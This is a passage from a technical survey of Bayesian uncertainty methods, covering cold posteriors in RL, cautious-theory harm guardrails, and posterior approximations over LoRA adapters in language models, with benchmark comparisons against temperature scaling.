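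van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, sampled such posteriors with ten parallel chains and explored by Thompson sampling. On four simplified Atari games, lower temperatures gave higher scores, down to $T = 0$, where every chain becomes a MAP estimate. This happened even in the game for which they had tuned the method at $T = 1$. More surprisingly, cooling also helped on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, where understated uncertainty ought to hurt. The agent at $T = 0$ still had ten different networks to choose from, however, so the result favours an ensemble over the sampled posterior, and does not show that exploration needs no uncertainty.

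The experiments used no data augmentation, which rules out one common cause of the cold posterior effect. Van der Vaart and colleagues suspect the prior and the likelihood. Extreme weights were more common in trained Q-networks than under a normal prior. Replacing the normal prior with a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution (not the Laplace approximation) improved the scores at $T = 1$. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks improved them further and nearly closed the gap in three games.

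The evidence on the likelihood is weaker. Temporal-difference errors failed a test of normality in all 19 environments. With a likelihood fitted to the errors of an already trained agent, $T = 1$ beat $T = 0$ in three of four games, but both scored far below agents with the normal likelihood. In the fourth game, neither learned anything. The fitted likelihood had a sharp peak that made training difficult, so the reversal may have occurred because the $T = 0$ agent trained badly.

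### Why two kinds of uncertainty are too few

BALD and Thompson sampling both rest on the idea that some uncertainty can be reduced. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two-way split is too coarse to say how much that reduction is worth. They start from a decision and its loss $\ell(a, z)$, where $a$ is the action and $z$ the unknown fact. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

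$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\bigl[\ell(a, z)\bigr]$$

The appropriate measure of uncertainty depends on the loss. It is the variance for a numerical guess with squared error and the entropy for a probability forecast with log loss.

Choosing whom to test by reduction in uncertainty can give a different answer from choosing by reduction in expected loss. Suppose treating a patient incurs a loss of 1, leaving the disease untreated incurs a loss of 10, and a perfect test is available. One patient has the disease with probability 0.5. Without the test, the doctor treats, for a loss of 1. The test lowers the expected loss to 0.5, a reduction of 0.5. Another patient has the disease with probability 0.08. Without the test, the doctor does not treat, and the expected loss is 0.8. The test lowers it to 0.08, a reduction of 0.72. The second patient should therefore be tested first, even though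 the test removes only 0.4 bits of uncertainty for that patient and 1 bit for the first.

How much new data can reduce uncertainty also depends on how the learner updates and which data it gathers, but the usual formula includes neither. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the expected reduction in $h$ from a realistic amount of new data. This estimate still depends on how well the model can simulate the data.

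In the setups they examined, total entropy was better than BALD at estimating how far uncertainty would eventually fall, yet BALD chose more useful examples. They attribute this to BALD more closely tracking how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, which is useful because active learning adds only a few labels at a time. They don't claim that this holds everywhere. Because some parameters have little influence on the predictions that matter, choosing examples to improve those predictions directly can work better than BALD.

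### Referring a case to a person

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that when an AI system in a safety-critical setting is highly uncertain, it should refer the case to a human expert or postpone the decision until more data arrive. If a mistake is ten times as bad as using an expert's time, and the expert is always right, the system should refer every case in which its probability of error exceeds 0.1. This rule needs only a calibrated probability, which temperature scaling may provide.

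Posterior averaging could help more when the expert has time for a fixed number of cases, because it can change which cases have the lowest confidence and are therefore referred. Temperature scaling cannot do this when there are two classes. On unfamiliar inputs, whether averaging improves the choice depends on the prior and the approximation, as the results on corrupted images showed.

The two-way split is also a poor guide to who can help. An expert may immediately recognise a rare disease that the model would need thousands of scans to learn. If a scan is too blurred to show the disease, the expert may be as uncertain as the model, and the patient needs a new scan. Papamarkou and colleagues make a reasonable case for deferral but don't test it experimentally.

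### Listening to the most cautious hypothesis

Averaging over plausible theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose ten theories of the world are equally plausible. Under nine of them, an action has a 0.001 probability of causing harm, and under the tenth the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.051, so a system that tolerates a risk of 0.1 would act. If the tenth theory is true, the real risk is 0.5. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action against the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

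One way to bound the risk of harm is to pick the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. If observations are independent and come from the same source, the true risk is no higher than that theory predicts once there is enough data, because the posterior concentrates on the truth. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

An agent's own actions change what it sees, so a second result drops the assumption of independence. It uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that this posterior ever falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its prior value is therefore at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.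 If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory always stays on the list with probability at least $1 - \delta$. While it is on the list, the highest risk predicted by any listed theory is an upper bound on the real risk.

They tested the idea on a ten-option bandit that explodes and ends the game if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee required an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ that close to zero, the guardrail was too strict to be useful. It rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With middling values, the guardrail performed much like one based on the ordinary posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5.

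The choice of risk threshold matters even when an agent knows the exact risk of each action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of an explosion, has a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

The bounds also assume that the true theory is on the original list with a positive prior probability, that someone can compute the posterior, and that harm has a definition. Bengio and colleagues treat all three as open problems, along with limiting excessive caution and searching quickly for the worst plausible theory. Computing the posterior is especially hard here because the bounds depend on improbable theories, which common approximations represent worst. An ensemble of ten networks must either omit a theory with a posterior probability of one in a thousand or give it at least a hundred times too much weight. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail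 will accept may also find ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

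## What does a posterior add to a large language model?

Most of the experiments so far used networks with at most tens of millions of weights. Open language models have billions, so researchers usually compute a posterior over only a small set of weights that they train themselves. Such a posterior makes a fine-tuned model much less overconfident when there are few training examples. A single temperature often does the same with less computation, so the main reason to use a posterior is to do what a temperature cannot.

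### Why the posterior covers only the adapter

A full covariance matrix, already impractical for 100 million weights, would fill 256 exabytes for a model with 8 billion. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a much smaller target. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Engineers call the pair an adapter.

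Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write the posterior average for such a model as

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, A, B)\; p(A, B \mid D)\; dA\, dB$$

where $D$ is the fine-tuning data. The integral runs over adapters only and treats $W_0$ as exactly known. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about everything the model learned before fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few hundred questions about X-rays, and the model learned a false fact about a drug in pretraining. If the sampled adapters barely affect the answer about that drug, they will all repeat the error, and their average will be as confident as the original model. Someone who uses a model without fine-tuning it has no adapter, and so gets no posterior at all.

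The adapter also has redundant directions. With one input, one output and rank 1, it contributes $w_1 w_2 x$, the function on which a simple Laplace approximation underfits.

### From a trained adapter to a distribution

After ordinary fine-tuning, Laplace-LoRA fits a normal distribution around the trained adapter's weights, using Kronecker-factored curvature. It also linearises the model's outputs, which avoids underfitting.

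Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) also starts from a trained adapter but needs no curvature. It adds normal noise to $A$, with less noise in the directions that $B$ amplifies most. A binary search then finds the largest overall noise level that keeps the loss on a chosen dataset within a tolerance. Samplawski and colleagues used the training data and a tolerance of 0.3 per cent. The tolerance, rather than a prior and a likelihood, sets the width of the distribution, so the distribution is a posterior only in a loose sense.

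The other two methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. Bayesian LoRA by Backprop (BLoB) uses mean-field variational inference to learn a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$, while $B$ remains a point estimate. ScalaBL places a short vector $s$ between the two matrices and gives only that vector a distribution:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$$

At rank 8 and with 4,096 inputs, BLoB learns 32,768 variances for each adapted matrix and ScalaBL learns eight.

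### Better answers, worse probabilities

The Bayesian Adaptation Gym benchmark compares these methods with ordinary fine-tuning, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and temperature scaling. Samplawski and colleagues tested text models from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions with 2 to 8 billion that also accept images. They put rank-8 adapters in every attention layer and in the output layer, averaged ten samples per prediction for the sampling methods, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Samplawski also led the earlier work on ScalaBL, so the benchmark is not wholly independent of the methods it compares.

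In one task, Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fills a blank in a sentence. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on 640 examples raised its accuracy from 0.511 to 0.760 but worsened its negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 1.656 to 2.614. Giving each noun a probability of 50 per cent every time would have produced an NLL of 0.693. If the correct answers added nothing to the loss, the wrong ones added about 10.9 each on average, which means the model typically gave the right noun a probability of about 2 in 100,000 when it chose the wrong one.

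The table compares methods on this model. The first three columns of figures use 640 training examples and the last uses 10,234.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.760 | 0.227 | 2.614 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.760 | 0.126 | 0.583 | 0.369 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.759 | 0.225 | 2.373 | 0.359 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.760 | 0.198 | 1.803 | 0.358 |
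| Laplace-LoRA | 0.760 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.338 |
| TFB | 0.761 | 0.199 | 1.867 | 0.361 |
| BLoB | 0.771 | 0.108 | 0.613 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.761 | 0.125 | 0.648 | 0.390 |

With 640 examples, BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA removed most of the excess loss, while dropout removed little. With 10,234 examples, the methods differed little. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adaptation is most useful when training data are scarce.

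However, the experiment varies more than the amount of data. If every run had the standard 5,000 steps of four examples, the model saw each example about 31 times in the set of 640 and about twice in the set of 10,234. Repeated passes over a small dataset are a well-known cause of overconfidence, so stopping earlier might have closed part of the gap without a posterior.

A low calibration error can also mean that a method has learned nothing. On the same 640 examples, BLoB gave the smallest model an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.401 for ordinary fine-tuning. But BLoB's accuracy was 0.501 and its NLL was 0.694, which is what constant guessing would produce. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.574.

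With Laplace-LoRA, models were sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. The 14-billion-weight model answered 97 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, yet its ECE was 0.408. At that accuracy, overconfidence could add at most about 0.03 to the ECE, so the model must have been severely underconfident.

### How much of this can a temperature do?

Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL in the table for the small dataset, but Samplawski and colleagues gave it a large advantage by fitting the temperature on up to 30,164 held-out examples, 47 times as many as they used to train the adapter. The last column shows that anyone with that many labelled examples would do better to train on some of them.

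The result also held without that advantage on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions with 1,119 training examples and only 299 held-out ones. Temperature scaling lowered the 8-billion-weight model's NLL from 0.833 to 0.277, close to BLoB's 0.258, and gave a slightly better ECE than BLoB. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

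They also argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong tasks. Fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on ARC-Challenge, because the model either knew the answers already or could not learn them from the training set. A Bayesian method can then do little except correct the model's confidence. They therefore added tasks with more to learn, such as evaluating a logic circuit, and tasks that combine text with images.

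The strongest evidence that a posterior helps on familiar data comes from MathVerse, a set of multiple-choice questions about mathematical diagrams. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight image model reached an accuracy of 0.513 with an NLL of 4.757. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL to 1.136 but could not improve the answers. ScalaBL reached an accuracy of 0.584 with an NLL of 1.072, and BLoB reached 0.569 and 1.218. The test set had only 315 questions, so ScalaBL's lead in accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning is about 22 questions, and an ordinary ensemble gained nearly as much.

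ScalaBL's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared on a task with 10,000 training examples, in which the model matched a plotted curve to its formula. ScalaBL was worse on both accuracy (0.948 versus 0.966) and NLL (0.141 versus 0.092).

### Noisy scans and unfamiliar subjects

Posterior averaging ought to be most valuable when the inputs change. To test this, Samplawski and colleagues trained the image model on yes-or-no questions about medical scans, then added increasing noise to the test images. Every method became much less accurate. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuning remained confident in its wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA, TFB, BLoB and ScalaBL were more uncertain about their wrong answers. Temperature scaling was again competitive. Because this comparison covers only wrong answers, a method can do well by lowering its confidence on every answer, without separating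 the doubtful ones from the rest.

In another test, the 8-billion-weight text model trained on elementary science questions and then answered questions in five academic subjects. In computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics, the temperature gave a lower NLL than any other method, although it was fitted only on the elementary questions. In physics it scored 0.965, compared with 1.215 for BLoB and 1.692 for ordinary fine-tuning. BLoB and ScalaBL beat it only in biology. The temperature's success is surprising, because a temperature treats familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. It may have worked because the fine-tuned model was overconfident on both by a similar factor.

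The logic task allowed a cleaner change between training and test data, because the same problem can appear as a circuit diagram or a formula. With ordinary fine-tuning, the accuracy of a model trained on formulas fell from 84 to 65 per cent when it was tested on diagrams. BLoB reached 74 per cent on the diagrams and had a lower NLL, but its confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.145 compared with 0.108.

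### Choosing labels, and paying for samples

Samplawski and colleagues see a stronger case for a posterior in active learning. They started with ten labelled examples of the plot-and-formula task. In each round they trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples and labelled the ten with the highest scores. The Bayesian methods scored examples by the disagreement between posterior samples (BALD), and the others by the entropy of a single prediction. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimates, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because the curvature was hard to estimate from so few examples.

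Each method both chose its training examples and learned from them, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two steps. BLoB and ScalaBL already gave better probabilities after training on small fixed datasets, so they could have performed best here even if they chose examples no better than the other methods did. Training the same method on each set of chosen examples would separate the two effects.

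These benefits come with longer running times. Averaging ten samples means running the model ten times for each prediction, while temperature scaling needs one run. Most methods needed no more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, since the samples can run one after another, but Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew steeply with model size. Training typically took only 5 to 20 minutes.

### A small matrix behind each adapter

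*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives both $A$ and $B$ a distribution, each controlled by a small random matrix that was 9 by 9 in the main experiments. A learned transformation called a normalizing flow lets the distribution of each small matrix be non-normal. Fixed rules then expand each sampled matrix into a full-sized $A$ or $B$. The method added 0.42 million trainable weights to an adapter of 4.48 million and took about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA.

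It had the best accuracy on five of six question-answering tasks with Llama-2-7B, an older model, and the best NLL on four. On Winogrande with 640 examples, it reduced the ECE from 0.308 to 0.049, the 84 per cent reduction that Lin and colleagues highlight. But its NLL there was 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63, temperature scaling's 0.68 and the 0.69 of a constant guess. A few extremely confident mistakes can raise the NLL a lot while adding little to the ECE, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions.

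Two training details make the comparison harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues used label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of each label's probability evenly over the possible answers and so discourages extreme confidence by itself. They also report that they stopped training each method at its lowest validation NLL. But ordinary LoRA's test NLL on Winogrande was 2.75, four times that of guessing, which is hard to reconcile with that stopping rule.

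Their results on larger models concern written solutions to mathematics problems, which are closer to how people use language models than multiple-choice questions are.

| Model and method | NLL of reasoning | ECE of reasoning | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion: ordinary fine-tuning | 2.165 | 0.122 | 49.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.960 | 0.107 | 49.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.810 | 0.071 | 49.8 |
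| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.513 | 0.058 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion: ordinary fine-tuning | 1.096 | 0.090 | 61.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.021 | 0.089 | 61.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.904 | 0.071 | 61.8 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.721 | 0.063 | 61.9 |

On these long answers, temperature scaling helped little and the posterior helped a lot, the reverse of most of the benchmark's multiple-choice results. The number of correct answers hardly changed. If the pattern holds up, long answers would be a better argument for a posterior than the usual tests. So far the evidence comes from one dataset and two models, and Lin and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these figures.

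### English and Samoan

Duffield and colleagues tested whether epistemic uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar text. They trained only the last attention layer (218 million weights) of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on science textbooks, so the posterior covered only part of the model, as it does with LoRA. They ran ten chains with the parallel form of the sampler from their film-review experiment. The test used 100 scientific statements in English with the last word missing, and the same statements translated into Samoan.

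The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that the model is more uncertain about a randomly chosen Samoan statement than about a randomly chosen English one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
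| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Samples from one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Averaging ten networks accounted for two-thirds of the headline improvement from 0.80 to 0.95, raising the score for total uncertainty to 0.90. Separating out the epistemic part added the remaining 0.05. The comparison did not include an ordinary ensemble of ten networks, which would differ from these chains only by the sampler's small added noise. The result is therefore good evidence for using several networks, but weak evidence that they must be samples from a posterior.

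A single chain scored 0.17, meaning that in 83 per cent of pairs its samples disagreed more about the English statement than about the Samoan one. Duffield and colleagues think the chain stayed in one mode, so averaging its samples added little. That would explain a score near 0.5, but not one so far below it.

The test was also small and easy. It used 200 texts, half of them translations of the others, and a simple language detector could have separated the two halves. Detecting wrong claims in fluent English would be more useful and much harder.

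### Does a prompt already produce a posterior average?

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and there is a simple argument that it should resemble Bayesian inference.

Suppose that each training text comes from first drawing a task $w$ from some distribution $p(w)$ and then drawing a series of examples of that task. The network trains to predict each item from the earlier ones, and its loss is the log loss. By the guarantee about log loss, a network that minimised it perfectly would have to output the posterior average:

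$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid \text{examples})\; dw$$

For example, a network could be trained on sequences of tosses from many coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a coin's first three tosses are heads, the best forecast is a 4/5 probability of heads on the next toss. The network can learn to give this answer with one fixed setting of its weights and without storing a distribution over biases.

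This average accounts for uncertainty about which task the prompt contains, while a posterior over an adapter accounts for uncertainty about whether the network has learned the right function. The coin network might correctly give 4/5 after three heads but give a badly wrong forecast after 300 heads, because no training sequence was that long. Nothing in the prompt would reveal the mistake, but differences between the forecasts of separately trained networks might. The two kinds of averaging can therefore complement each other.

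The argument also depends on conditions that real language models only partly meet. Training never minimises the loss perfectly, and a low loss is weak evidence of good predictions on prompts unlike the training texts. Many models are later trained to follow instructions or earn rewards, which no longer aims to minimise log loss on text.

One way to test a model's forecasts is to check whether they form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster must satisfy

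$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\bigl[\,p(y_2 = \text{heads} \mid D, y_1)\,\bigr] = p(y_1 = \text{heads} \mid D)$$

where $D$ now stands for the examples seen so far. After three heads, the forecast is 0.8. Another head would raise it to 5/6 and a tail would lower it to 2/3. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, the average is $0.8 \times 5/6 + 0.2 \times 2/3 = 0.8$. Now suppose a language model moves to 0.9 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. Its average is 0.82, so it expects to become more confident of heads before it has seen any new evidence. No prior could justify that.

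To run the check, one lets the model generate further examples, adds them to the prompt and sees whether its forecasts drift on average. Shuffling the examples is another check, since coin tosses that give two heads and a tail should lead to the same forecast in any order.

A model that always answers 0.5 passes both checks, so passing would not prove that a model learns well. Failing rules out a useful way to measure uncertainty, which is to simulate many futures from the model's forecasts instead of sampling its weights. For a Bayesian forecaster, the long-run share of heads varies across these futures exactly as its posterior does. If the forecasts drift, part of the variation comes from the drift, so it no longer measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing the examples.

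### What carries over to larger models?

The benchmark covers a wide enough range of sizes to show a trend. This table gives the ECE on elementary science questions after fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples.

| Weights (billions) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.209 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 1.7 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
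| 14 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

BLoB's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning fell from 0.157 to 0.021, mainly because the larger models had less overconfidence to correct. On familiar tasks, much larger models may therefore gain little from BLoB. The trend was weaker when data were scarce. With 640 Winogrande examples, ordinary fine-tuning still had an ECE of 0.201 at 14 billion weights, and BLoB halved it.

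Extrapolation beyond these sizes is uncertain. The largest model that Lin and colleagues tested has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas the largest models often write long answers or carry out tasks with many steps, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. Repeating such a task ten times would take far more computation than repeating a one-word answer.

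The adapter posterior leaves out pretraining by definition, whatever the model's size. This omission may matter more for very large models, since people often use them for questions that no fine-tuning set covers.
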